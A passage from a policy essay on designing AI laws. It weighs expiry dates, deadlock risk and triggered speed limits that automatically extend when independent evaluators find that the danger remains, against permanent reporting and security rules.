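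The law should also specify who decides and what happens if they can't tell, as METR couldn't with Anthropic's July models. It could require a mild measure when the evidence is uncertain, such as more testing before the company uses the model internally, and require stronger evidence for a speed limit.

Expiry dates limit the cost of the opposite mistake, passing a strict law that turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose the broad rule in the model costs 1 a year and would last ten years, so `C` is 10. If it expires after three years, `C` is only 3. Someone who puts `p` at 0.1 and `w` at 0.5 would then favor acting early, because waiting costs 5.1. Expiry also makes supporters show that the rule is still worth having, instead of leaving opponents to find the votes for repeal.

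A useful law with an expiry date could lapse because Congress is deadlocked. New York's RAISE Act took 22 months from introduction to taking effect, so if renewing a three-year law took as long, legislators would have to start 14 months after it came into force. An AI company might also put off expensive security work if the requirement had only a year left. Pindyck points out that businesses would probably delay some investment in cutting pollution if they thought the government might drop the policy.

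Expiry dates therefore suit speed limits better than they suit security rules or incident reporting, which are less burdensome and become more useful with time. A legislature could make the reporting rules permanent and set a triggered speed limit to expire after six months, with an automatic extension if independent evaluators find that the danger remains. The limit would stay in place while the danger lasted, even if legislators were deadlocked, and a limit triggered by a false alarm would end after six months.
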